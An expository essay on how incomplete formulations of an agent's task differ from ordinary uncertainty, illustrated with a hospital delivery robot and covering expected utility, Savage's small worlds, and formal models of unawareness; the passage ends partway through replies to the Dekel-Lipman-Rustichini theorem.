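# Incomplete problem formulation and uncertainty in the design of AI agents

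## What a designer specifies when building an agent

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. A robot that delivers medicine in a hospital and a program that plays chess are both examples. Before an agent can choose, its designer must specify which actions it can take, which conditions of its surroundings it can tell apart, what may result from its actions, how probable those results are (or how the agent is to find that out), and which results count as better than others. These decisions make up the *formulation* of the agent's task.

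An agent is uncertain when it doesn't know which of the possibilities in its formulation is true. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, has well-developed tools for handling uncertainty. A formulation is incomplete when it lacks something that matters to the task. Whether the same tools can handle incompleteness depends on the assumptions behind them.

### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the basic parts with the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker has two possible actions (philosophers usually say "acts"), taking the umbrella or leaving it. The two states, rain and no rain, are outside the walker's control but affect how things turn out. The three outcomes, which the walker cares about for their own sake, are being dry but encumbered, being dry and free, and being wet.

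The framework assumes that in every possible case, exactly one listed state holds, the walker performs exactly one listed action, and exactly one listed outcome follows. This is a strong assumption because it excludes the possibility that a walk ends in a way the designer didn't list.

Each outcome then gets a number, its *utility*, which measures how good it is or how strongly the agent prefers it. The *expected utility* of an action $A$ is

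$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The value of an action $A$ is the sum of the utilities $U(o)$ of the outcomes $o$ in the set of outcomes $O$, each multiplied by the probability $P_A(o)$ that the outcome comes about if the agent does $A$. According to the theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest value. Suppose rain has probability 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for staying dry with an umbrella, 10 for staying dry without one, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

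The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities are 4, 8 and 2 instead of 5, 10 and 0, the walker still ranks the three outcomes the same way, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should now leave it behind. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the advice. A designer who knows only that a late delivery is worse than a prompt one, and a collision worse than either, does not yet know enough to set the utilities.

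### The hospital robot

Suppose a robot has to carry medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward, and its designer has given it two routes. Corridor A is short but occasionally blocked. Corridor B is longer and, in the formulation, always passable. The designer puts the probability that A is clear at 0.9 and assigns the payoffs below, which serve as utilities.

| Action | Corridor A clear (probability 0.9) | Corridor A blocked (probability 0.1) | Expected payoff |
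|---|---|---|---|
| Take corridor A | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Take corridor B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For corridor A the sum is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 9 − 2 = 7. Corridor B gives 5 either way, so the robot takes A.

The robot can choose correctly even with a poor estimate of the probability. If $p$ is the probability that A is clear, the expected payoff of A is $10p - 20(1-p)$, which exceeds B's payoff of 5 whenever $p$ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. With a camera at the mouth of corridor A, the robot could take A when A is clear and B when A is blocked, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. This is 2.5 more than it would expect from always taking A, so the robot should look if looking reduces its payoff by less than 2.5.

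The probability can change, and the best action can change with it, but the two corridors, the two conditions of corridor A, and the payoffs 10, −20 and 5 stay fixed. The designer wrote these down before the robot calculated anything. No step in the calculation adds a row or a column to the table, and the robot uses the camera only to find out which of the two existing columns it is in. Because the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1, the formulation in effect rules out a third condition of the corridor.

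### Decisions in sequence

A real delivery takes many choices, and each one changes the situation in which the robot makes the next. The usual model for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which came out of operations research in the 1950s and now underlies most of *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) gives the common definition, a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

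- $S$ is the set of states. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as the set of all possible situations of the environment, and adds that a state should contain all the information the decision needs. Given the present state and action, the earlier history then makes no difference to what happens next (the "Markov" property).
- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition probability, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
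- $R(s, a)$ is the reward, a single number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Some authors let it depend on the next state as well, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two forms as interchangeable.
- $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

The agent follows a *policy* $\pi$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its aim is a policy that maximizes

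$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. In words: add up the rewards along the way, shrink each one according to how late it comes, and average over all the courses events might take under that policy. This is expected utility again, with the discounted sum of rewards as the utility of a whole course of events. The choice between two corridors is the special case with one step.

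A fuller model of the hospital robot might include forty positions, ten battery levels and the two conditions of corridor A, which makes 40 × 10 × 2 = 800 states. In larger systems, the designer specifies a format, such as the pixels of a camera image, instead of listing each state. The states are all the values that format can represent.

The reward stands in for the designer's goal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the designer does not state the goal to the agent explicitly but defines rewards that, when the agent maximizes them, lead it to do what the designer wanted. For example, a designer who wants an agent to find the shortest way out of a maze can set a reward of −1 per time step, which the agent maximizes by leaving in as few steps as possible.

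A learning agent discovers a good deal about how its surroundings work, but in the standard setting its designer still specifies the possible states and actions. According to the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, the agent begins with these two sets but lacks the transition probabilities and the reward function. It then uses trial and error to form estimates about the listed states and actions.

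### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived the rule of maximizing expected utility from a set of postulates about consistent preference. He also worried about where the lists come from, more than many people who later used his theory. He defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", where "the world" means whatever object the person is concerned with, even a single egg.

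In Savage's best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, possibly rotten, into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage considered the objection that the cook may not know what the actions lead to, for instance whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet. He answered that the cook can combine the two conditions of the egg with the two answers to the culinary question and work with four states. He thought it obvious that this solution works in general. It turns ignorance about consequences into ordinary uncertainty about states, provided that the cook has thought of the question.

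Savage summed up his approach in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its logical extreme, he wrote, it would require a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of his life, against every possible state of the world, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, and he thought the same of planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way. People therefore confine their attention to *small worlds*, simplified problems cut out of the larger one, in which they can look before they leap. *Making decisions in large worlds* applies the companion proverb to large worlds, where there are bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them.

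Savage said that he could give no criteria for choosing a small world and that the choice was probably a matter of judgment and experience. He was clearer about how a small world relates to the larger one. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 states. Someone interested only in the one brown egg among them has two states, and "the brown egg is rotten" merges 2,048 states of the larger world. A small world in his sense comes from neglecting distinctions, such as which of the other eggs are rotten, and not from leaving states out. He allowed that leaving states out may be useful too, when a person regards them as virtually impossible. For a designer, these two simplifications are very different. The robot's "corridor A blocked" merges a parked bed with a locked fire door, so the robot still has a state that covers either one, but it has no state for a situation that the designer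 has left out.

Merging also has risks, which Savage discussed in a later chapter. In his example, a man called Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. These look like three sure things, but the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm, and the value of either car depends on whether illness in the family leaves him short of money. A consequence that is fixed in the small world is therefore an uncertain prospect in the *grand world*, Savage's name for the whole problem of how to live. The robot's payoff of 10 is uncertain in the same way, because the value of a prompt delivery depends on the patient.

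This can distort the probabilities. Let $g$ and $h$ be two prizes, with $h$ the better one, and let $B$ be an event on which Jones might bet. Savage showed that the probability $Q(B)$ read off from Jones's preferences inside the small world relates to his grand-world probability $P(B)$ by

$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E(h - g \mid B)}{E(h - g)}$$

The fraction is the advantage of $h$ over $g$ when $B$ happens, divided by its average advantage. Suppose that Jones has a 0.1 chance of moving to a warm city, and that the convertible is worth 30 more than the sedan there and 10 more anywhere else. Its average advantage is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, so $Q$ = 0.1 × 30/12 = 0.25. If we inferred Jones's probabilities from bets with cars as prizes, he would seem to think the move two and a half times as likely as he does. The two probabilities agree if the event has no bearing on what a car is worth to him,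 such as the draw of a lottery number. Savage called a small world whose probabilities match the grand world's a *microcosm*, and one that satisfies his postulates but whose probabilities need not match a *pseudo-microcosm*. He felt that the danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm was remote, but he could find no practical test for telling them apart, and he called that "ground for caution".

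Later writers have sometimes simplified Savage's position. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) reports a common criticism, that his theory presupposes an exhaustive list of events, and adds that Savage himself called such an assumption "preposterous". In his book, he applies the word to the look-before-you-leap principle carried to extremes, which is slightly different. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) objects that on Savage's view, taking more into account can never change the choice of act, when in practice it plainly can. That objection fits his ideal of a person who has already thought of everything, but it overlooks the pseudo-microcosm, his own account of how a simplified model can go wrong. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) borrows his terms for a narrower purpose, calling a world small when the number of states is small relative to the decision-maker's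 cognitive ability. Bigness then depends on computing power, and the list of states is given from the start, whereas Savage also had doubts about how anyone should draw up that list.

### Whose list it is

So far we have treated the formulation as a single thing, but the designer and the agent may have different lists, and an outside observer may have a longer list than either.

A game from *Foundations of Computational Agents* shows the difference between what a designer knows and what an agent knows. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. A prize may lie in one of the four corners or be absent, monsters appear at certain squares and damage the agent, and a repair station undoes the damage. The designer builds the state from the agent's position, whether it is damaged, and where the prize is, which gives 25 × 2 × 5 = 250 states. The agent starts with only these states and four actions.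 It does not know what a prize is or that damage exists, and it has to discover by chance what the repair station does.

The designer deliberately left the monsters out of the state. They appear and disappear so quickly that seeing one doesn't help predict the future, and the transition probabilities already include the danger of standing on a monster's square. An agent's list of states can therefore be much less detailed than its designer's and still be good enough for the task.

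*Decision Flexibility* (2013) describes two imaginary helpers that are useful to an outside observer. The *clairvoyant* can answer any question about a variable that the agent has explicitly defined. The *psychic* can also answer open-ended questions. Asked whether anything strange will happen on the next coin toss, the psychic might reply that your opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air, which no question about heads or tails would have revealed. Economists make a related distinction when they model *unawareness*, an agent's lack of any representation of a possibility. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) defines a decision-maker as unaware of an event if the states in their subjective state space cannot describe it. To apply this definition to a particular case, someone else has to be able to describe the event, though that person's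 list of possibilities may also have gaps.

In the hospital, the designer may know about a service lift but have left it out to keep the problem simple, so the robot can choose only between the two corridors. A longtime porter may know that corridor B closes during fire drills, which never occurred to the designer. The robot's calculation could use a clairvoyant's report on whether corridor A is clear this morning, but not the porter's information, because its formulation assigns corridor B a value of 5 whatever happens.

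## How an incomplete formulation differs from uncertainty

An agent is uncertain when it does not know which of the possibilities in its formulation is true, whereas a formulation is incomplete when it lacks a state, action, outcome or feature that matters to the task. A feature is a variable that describes one part of a state, such as a robot's battery level. An omission matters if adding the missing item, with its correct probability and payoff, would change which action is best.

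The hospital robot can express its uncertainty in the terms of its formulation, for example by assigning a probability of 0.9 to corridor A being clear. But nobody can describe a particular gap in a formulation using only that formulation's terms.

### A wet floor

Suppose that cleaners mop corridor A at irregular hours, so that its floor is wet on 2% of trips. A robot that drives onto the wet floor slips and falls, with a payoff of −500. The designer never thought of this. On the other 98% of trips the original table is correct, so corridor A is really worth

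$$0.98 \times 7 + 0.02 \times (-500) = 6.86 - 10 = -3.14$$

while corridor B is still worth 5. The robot still calculates 7 for A, so it takes the worse route every time.

Leaving out a rarer hazard would have been harmless. If the floor is wet with probability $w$, corridor A is worth $7(1-w) - 500w$, which falls below 5 only when $w$ exceeds 2/507, or about one trip in 250. By the definition above, omitting a floor that is wet once in a thousand trips does not make the formulation incomplete for this choice.

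Suppose the robot learns from experience. It logs each trip as "clear" or "blocked", but a trip that ends in a fall gets no entry. The robot estimates the value of corridor A from the share of clear trips in the log. The standard error of that estimate (roughly, how far off it is likely to be by chance) is 0.9 after 100 logged trips and 0.09 after 10,000. The robot therefore becomes more confident in its estimate of 7, which is 10.14 too high. The camera at the mouth of the corridor doesn't correct this error, because a wet corridor has no obstacle in it and looks clear. The true value of always checking the camera first is 0.98 × 9.5 − 10 = −0.69, still well below 5.

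Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) draw much the same distinction in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*. They argue that the need for interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning system reaches its outputs, comes from incompleteness in how people have formalized the problem. They note that an estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it formally. Some unknowns, such as those due to a small data set or poor sensors, result in quantified variance, while incompleteness results in "some kind of unquantified bias". In the robot's case, the standard errors are the variance and the 10.14 is the bias, which we can quantify only because we know about the mop.

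### A lift

The contrast between variance and bias fits the wet floor example well, but it doesn't cover every kind of gap. Suppose the designer never listed the option of sending the robot by the service lift, which is worth 9. The table below gives the robot's choice under four formulations.

| What the designer listed | Robot takes | Calculated payoff | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corridors, A clear or blocked | Corridor A | 7 | −3.14 |
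| The same, plus the wet floor | Corridor B | 5 | 5 |
| The same, plus the lift but not the wet floor | Lift | 9 | 9 |
| The same, plus both | Lift | 9 | 9 |

In the second row, every number the robot uses is correct, but it still gets 4 less than it could have because the best option was not among its actions.

In the third row, the lift is on the list, so the robot never enters corridor A and leaving out the wet floor does no harm. Whether an omission matters therefore depends on what else the formulation contains, and a designer who checks possible omissions one at a time can misjudge each one.

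### What a formulation can lack

The definition names four kinds of missing item.

- **States.** The wet floor is a condition of the world that no column of the table describes. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the general case under the heading of safety: for a complex task, nobody can write a complete list of the scenarios in which the system may fail.
- **Actions.** The lift is one.
- **Outcomes.** The designer may have listed prompt, late and failed deliveries, when a vaccine can arrive promptly and too warm to use. In a medical example from Doshi-Velez and Kim, a system optimizes the control of cholesterol without considering how likely patients are to keep to the treatment.
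- **Features.** Here the list of states seems to cover everything, but the states are too coarse to settle what an action leads to.

*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example of a missing feature. A person can buy an umbrella, save the money, or invest it in Haiti, and has thought only about whether it will rain. The umbrella is worth 5 in rain and 6 in dry weather, while saving is worth 0 in rain and 8 in dry weather. The investment is worth 10 in either weather if Haiti stays calm and −100 if there is a revolution. "Rain" and "no rain" cover all the possible weather, but neither determines the investment's payoff. Someone who takes it for granted that there will be no revolution values the investment at 10 in both cases and invests whatever the forecast. With even odds of rain, the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average and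 saving is worth 4, so investing is no longer the best choice once the probability of a revolution exceeds about 4%.

The line between a missing state and a missing feature is not sharp. If "corridor A clear" means clear and dry, the robot has no state for a wet floor. If it means only that nothing stands in the way, the state includes the wet floor, but its payoff of 10 is wrong. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, finds the same two readings in ordinary bets. Bob, who has never thought of earthquakes, considers a bet that pays him $10 if it rains and costs him $10 if it doesn't. He may mean rain whatever else happens, in which case he has only neglected a detail. Or he may be assuming, without noticing, that there will be no earthquake, in which case his idea of the bet does not specify what he receives if there is one.

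The objective can also be incomplete. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention fairness, which may be too abstract to encode completely, and scientific understanding, where we have no complete way of stating what knowledge is. They also include trade-offs between two well-defined goals, such as privacy and prediction quality. That case seems mixed to me, because each goal may be complete on its own. The designer is uncertain if she can list several possible rates of exchange between the goals but doesn't know which is right, whereas if she hasn't written down any rate, the formulation lacks part of its utility function.

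### Why no designer can list everything

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) uses the more familiar terms *known unknowns*, for uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and *unknown unknowns*, for aspects that its models do not capture. The robot's blocked corridor is a known unknown, and the wet floor is an unknown unknown.

Dietterich gives two objections to the suggestion that engineers should build complete models. The first is that they can't. AI researchers have long known about the *qualification problem*, the impossibility of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. For example, a car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in its tailpipe, among other conditions. The *ramification problem* is the similar impossibility of listing all of an action's consequences.

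His second reason is that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. In machine learning, the error rate grows roughly with the complexity of the model divided by the amount of training data. Adding ten two-valued features, such as whether the floor is wet and whether a fire drill is on, to the 800-state version of the hospital robot would give it 800 × 2¹⁰ = 819,200 states. The same number of trips would then give the robot about a thousandth as much experience of each state. Leaving things out is therefore part of good design, but it is hard to know which omissions matter.

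Nine years earlier, Horvitz (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, had described agents that must cope with "inescapable incompleteness in sensing, reasoning, and representation". This notion is wider than the one defined above, because only incompleteness in representation is a gap in the formulation. Poor sensing mostly leaves an agent uncertain among possibilities it can represent, and limited reasoning leaves it with unfinished calculations. The slides of the talk, Horvitz's *AAAI Presidential Address*, likewise list limited representations separately from limited time and memory.

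Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list terms that other fields use for similar ideas, including "unforeseen contingencies", "unawareness" and "unknowledge" in economics and the "small worlds problem" in decision theory.

### Four conditions that resemble incompleteness

An agent may know every possible outcome without having definite probabilities for them. *Ambiguity and awareness* traces this problem to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work, which drew on the economist Frank Knight's work from 1921. In Ellsberg's best-known thought experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, even though everyone considering the bets knows that the ball drawn will be red, black or yellow.

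The standard treatment gives the agent several probability distributions, and a cautious agent judges each action by its lowest expected payoff among them. Suppose the robot knows only that corridor A is clear with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. The expected payoff of A is then between 4 and 8.5, and the cautious robot takes B. This happens to be the right choice, but the robot's calculation leaves out the wet floor. If better data narrow the range to between 0.85 and 0.95, the lowest expected payoff for A rises to 5.5 and the robot goes back to A. Even a robot that was certain of a blockage would value A at −20, because its table does not include the payoff of −500.

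Terminology can obscure the difference. In *Types of uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) also use "uncertainty" for doubts about the list of states, though they distinguish this "state space uncertainty" from ordinary uncertainty about which state is the true one.

**Hidden states.** An agent often cannot see which state it is in. Poker players can't see their opponents' cards, and Dietterich gives the number of information sets (situations that a player can tell apart) in one two-player form of the game as 10¹⁶¹. The formulation can still be complete, because the rules define every possible deal in advance. The robot's formulation is incomplete, even though it is small and a camera shows the robot the corridor.

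Overlooking the wet floor is different from giving it a probability of zero, although the robot's calculation is the same in both cases. If its table had a third column with a payoff of −500 and a probability of 0, the robot would still calculate 7 for corridor A. Dekel and colleagues propose a simple test to distinguish them, which is to tell the designer that the floor might or might not be wet. This carries no information about how likely a wet floor is, so a designer who had already ruled it out would have no reason to change anything, but one who had never thought of it may well redesign the route.

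Schipper (2010), in *Revealed Unawareness*, shows how choices can distinguish being unaware of an event from believing it has probability zero. A buyer of a firm faces three long contracts that are identical except for a clause about a possible lawsuit. The buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit under the first contract, and the seller bears it under the second. The seller also bears it under the third, but receives extra compensation from the buyer if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is indifferent between the first two may believe that a lawsuit has probability zero. A buyer who is indifferent between the second and third may believe that "no lawsuit" has probability zero. Nobody can believe both, since the two probabilities must add up to 1. But a buyer who overlooks the clause and has never thought of a lawsuit will be indifferent among all three.

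The test works only if the buyer doesn't notice the clause. Li observes that asking people to rank bets on an event necessarily makes them aware of it, so an experimenter may destroy the unawareness by trying to measure it. For missing actions, Li argues instead that a model that replaces unawareness with zero probabilities has to treat an option the agent never thought of as *dominated*, meaning no better than some other option in any case the agent takes seriously. But the lift is worth 9 and is the best option the robot could have, so we can't describe its absence from the list by giving some event probability zero.

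**Lack of computing time.** In a game such as chess or checkers, a program may have the full rules but be unable to identify the best move. Dietterich describes this as uncertainty due to incomplete computation, which deeper search can resolve. The robot had already finished its arithmetic, so a faster processor would have returned the same 7.

Dekel and colleagues stress that an unforeseen contingency need not be inconceivable, because people drafting a contract could often include it if they took enough time, but they don't get around to it. More thought would also help the robot's designer, but she would use the time to add to the list, whereas the chess program uses it to search among moves that the rules already define.

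### When the designer marks the gaps

Sometimes a designer knows which parts of a formulation are doubtful and can mark them. Planning programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They describe each action by its *preconditions* (facts that must hold before it) and its *effects* (facts that it makes true or false). *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018) uses models in which some preconditions and effects are labeled "possible". For example, lighting a gas burner may or may not require pressing a spark button. Each marked item is either real or not, so marking $K$ items gives $2^K$ possible models, exactly one of which is true.

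They illustrate this with an abstract problem that they take from Weber and Bryce (2011). Facts $p$ and $q$ hold at the start, and the goal is to make $g$ true. The three actions are:

- Action $a$ needs $p$ and $q$. It may also need $r$, may make $r$ true, and may make $p$ false.
- Action $b$ needs $p$. It makes $r$ true and $p$ false, and may make $q$ false.
- Action $c$ needs $r$ and may also need $q$. It makes $g$ true.

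There are five possible preconditions and effects, and each is either real or not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible models. On the most optimistic assumptions, doing $a$, $b$ and $c$ in order reaches the goal. But if a plan fails whenever one of its steps lacks a precondition, this plan works in only 6 of the 32 models, those where $a$ does not need $r$ and does not destroy $p$, and either $b$ does not destroy $q$ or $c$ does not need it. Doing only $b$ and $c$ works in 24. If each possible precondition or effect is real with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the shorter plan succeeds with probability 0.75 and the longer one with probability 0.1875.

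This is another case of uncertainty, despite the word "incomplete" in the paper's title. The planner has a list of 32 possibilities, which it can weigh and test by experiment to find out which one holds. All 32 are combinations of the same four facts and three actions, so none of them includes a wet floor that the designer did not think to mark.

Wellman and Heckerman (1987), in *The Role of Calculi in Uncertain Reasoning*, use "incomplete" in yet another sense, for decision models that lack some of the probabilities or utilities for the events they name. One way to fill such a gap is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy, the most evenly spread one that fits what is known. A robot that knew only that corridor A is either clear or blocked would give each possibility a probability of 0.5, and A would be worth −5. This method can supply a missing number but not a missing column, and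 Wellman and Heckerman acknowledge that the methods they review do not address missing strategies or events.

They also warn that ignorance and incompleteness "are two separate issues". A model can lack a probability because nobody knows it, but also because the modeler had limited resources or wanted a component that would work in many settings. We therefore cannot infer how ignorant the modeler is from how many probabilities are missing. The same applies to missing states and actions. A designer who leaves out the lift to save effort has an incomplete formulation without being ignorant. Conversely, someone can list every color of ball in an urn and have no idea how many there are of each.

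### The argument that incompleteness is harder

The robot's failures suggest a general argument:

1. An agent can give a probability and a payoff only to possibilities in its formulation, so it cannot weigh a possibility that the designer left out.
2. The gap gives the agent no signal. The calculation runs in the same way, and returns an equally definite answer, whether or not something is missing.
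3. Data that the agent gathers within its formulation need not remove the gap, however much data it gathers.
4. An uncertain agent can weigh the possibilities, notice how unsure it is, and gather data. By premises 1 to 3, none of these is sure to help when the formulation is incomplete. Incompleteness is therefore harder to handle than uncertainty.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if it concerns particular possibilities, such as a wet floor. It leaves open whether an agent could assign some probability to "anything else" without specifying what that might be.

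Premise 2 is true of the robot with its two columns, but it is too strong as a general claim. Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a vision system to sort insects from freshwater streams into 54 groups. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs, worms and other insects. The training method divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so the system had to label a twig as one of the 54 groups of insects. The researchers hoped it would be less confident about such images, and sometimes it was. But when they made it abstain at low confidence, with the threshold set so that its two error rates were equal, it rejected more than 20% of the insects it should have recognized and accepted more than 20% of the objects it should have rejected. Low confidence in such a system is therefore weak evidence that an object lies outside its categories.

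Premise 3 depends on what the agent records. Dekel and colleagues describe a commuter choosing a route to work. Construction sites, ambulances and places to buy gas could all affect the journey, and hardly anyone considers them all. As long as the commuter has a good estimate of how long each route takes, it makes no difference which of these factors he foresaw. The robot could benefit in the same way if it logged the payoff of every trip, falls included, instead of only whether the corridor was clear. Its average for corridor A would approach −3.14, and it would learn to take corridor B without ever having a state for a wet floor. This could take a while, since the chance of no fall is 36% over the first 50 trips and 13% over the first 100. Each fall also has a payoff of −500. The log would not lead the robot to the lift, because the robot can average payoffs only for actions it has taken.

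## Whether a standard model can represent what an agent is unaware of

So far we have looked at the robot's gap as people who know about the mop. Economists and logicians have tried to represent such gaps in a formal model of what an agent knows. A theorem from 1998 suggests that the standard model they use for limited information can't represent them. Under four conditions that each look reasonable, an agent in that model is never unaware of anything.

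### The standard model of knowledge

The model starts with a set of states, $\Omega$, and treats any subset of $\Omega$ as an *event*. Suppose an outside modeler lists four states of corridor A: clear and dry, clear and wet, blocked and dry, blocked and wet. The event "the floor is wet", or $W$, consists of the two wet states. For each state $\omega$, let $P(\omega)$ be the set of states that the agent's information leaves open when $\omega$ is the true one. The agent knows an event if the event holds in all of them:

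$$K(E) = \{\omega \in \Omega : P(\omega) \subseteq E\}$$

$K(E)$ is also an event, "the agent knows $E$", so we can apply $K$ to it. With $\neg$ for "not", $\neg K(E)$ is the event that the agent doesn't know $E$, and $K\neg K(E)$ is the event that the agent knows it doesn't know $E$.

The robot's camera can distinguish clear from blocked but not wet from dry, so the four states fall into two cells, one with both clear states and one with both blocked states. A model like this, in which every state lies in exactly one cell and the agent knows which, is *partitional*. Neither cell lies wholly inside $W$, so $K(W)$ is empty and $\neg K(W)$ is all of $\Omega$. Both cells lie inside $\Omega$, so $K\neg K(W) = \Omega$. This means that in every state, the robot in the model knows that it doesn't know the floor is wet. The model therefore describes a robot that is uncertain whether the floor is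 wet, but our robot has no column for wetness.

Every partition has the same effect. If an agent doesn't know $E$ at $\omega$, the cell containing $\omega$ is not wholly inside $E$, so the agent doesn't know $E$ at any state in that cell. The whole cell then lies inside $\neg K(E)$, so the agent knows that it doesn't know $E$. This property is called *negative introspection*. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man having a house built who fails to foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to claim that he knows he doesn't know about them.

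Some economists therefore gave up the partition. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt from John Geanakoplos, there are three possible states for Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. In state $a$ a human intruder makes the dog bark, in $b$ a canine intruder makes the cat howl, and in $c$ there is no intruder and no noise. Watson understands a bark or a howl but draws no conclusion from silence, so $P(a) = \{a\}$, $P(b) = \{b\}$ and $P(c) = \{a,b,c\}$. He does not know $\{a\}$ in states $b$ and $c$, but he knows that he does not know it only in $b$. In $c$ he does not know $\{a\}$, does not know that he does not know it, and so on at every level, which looks like unawareness.

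If we define $U(E)$, the event that Watson is unaware of $E$, as this complete lack of knowledge, then $U(\{a\}) = \{c\}$ but $U(\{c\})$ is empty. So in state $c$ Watson is unaware of $\{a\}$ and yet aware that he is unaware of it. This is a problem because, according to Dekel and colleagues, someone may know there is something he is unaware of but can't be aware of which event it is.

### The theorem

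Dekel and colleagues then stopped calculating $U$ from $K$ and allowed any operator $U$ that meets certain conditions. Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) presents the best-known version of their result, which uses four conditions that must hold for every event $E$.

1. *Plausibility*: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K\neg K(E)$. A robot that is unaware of a wet floor doesn't know that the floor is wet, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.
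2. *KU-introspection*: $KU(E) = \emptyset$. The robot never knows that a wet floor is something it is unaware of.
3. *AU-reflection* (AU introspection in the original paper): $U(E) \subseteq UU(E)$. A robot that is unaware of a wet floor is also unaware of being unaware of it. To consider whether it had overlooked wet floors, it would have to consider wet floors.
4. *Necessitation*: $K(\Omega) = \Omega$. In every state, the robot knows whatever is true in all states.

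The proof takes one line:

$$U(E) \subseteq UU(E) \subseteq \neg K\neg KU(E) = \neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset$$

Suppose that in some state the robot is unaware of the wet floor, $W$. By AU-reflection, it is also unaware of the event $U(W)$, so plausibility implies that it doesn't know $\neg KU(W)$. By KU-introspection, $KU(W)$ is empty, so $\neg KU(W)$ is all of $\Omega$. The robot therefore doesn't know $\Omega$, which contradicts necessitation, so no such state exists. The same argument works for any event $E$, so $U(E)$ is always empty.

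Any model that starts from the sets $P(\omega)$ satisfies the fourth condition. Each $P(\omega)$ is a subset of $\Omega$, so the definition of $K$ gives $K(\Omega) = \Omega$ whether or not the model is partitional.

The original paper also has two results with weaker conclusions. One replaces necessitation with *monotonicity*, the condition that if $E$ implies $F$, an agent who knows $E$ also knows $F$. An agent can then be unaware of something, but only in states where it knows nothing. This doesn't fit the robot, which knows from its camera that corridor A is clear but is unaware that floors get wet.

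Without necessitation and monotonicity, the other three conditions allow partial unawareness. Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the agent, in state $c$, is unaware of $\{c\}$ but knows $\{a,c\}$. However, the agent then knows that $a$ or $c$ holds without knowing that $a$, $b$ or $c$ holds. Their other, weaker result excludes such cases by adding *weak necessitation*, the condition that an agent who is aware of an event knows the trivial truths about it. Under this condition and the same three, an agent that is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

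They trace the problem to two assumptions in the standard model: every statement is either true or false in every state, and whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. "The corridor is clear or it isn't" and "the floor is wet or it isn't" are both true in all four states of the hospital model, so they are the same event in the model. A robot that knows the first must therefore also know the second, even if it has no way to represent water.

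### Replies to the theorem

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but deny that it supports the claim in the 1998 paper's title. They call a model's states "real" if they represent the situations under study. A model may also contain states that serve only to specify what the agent fails to know. The arguments for the conditions on unawareness concern real states, but the proof needs the conditions to hold in every state.

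They also argue that some states must violate KU-introspection. By AU-reflection and plausibility, an agent unaware of $p$ doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of $p$. In these models, an agent doesn't know something when that thing is false in at least one state the agent cannot rule out. So in at least one of those states, the agent does know that it is unaware of $p$.

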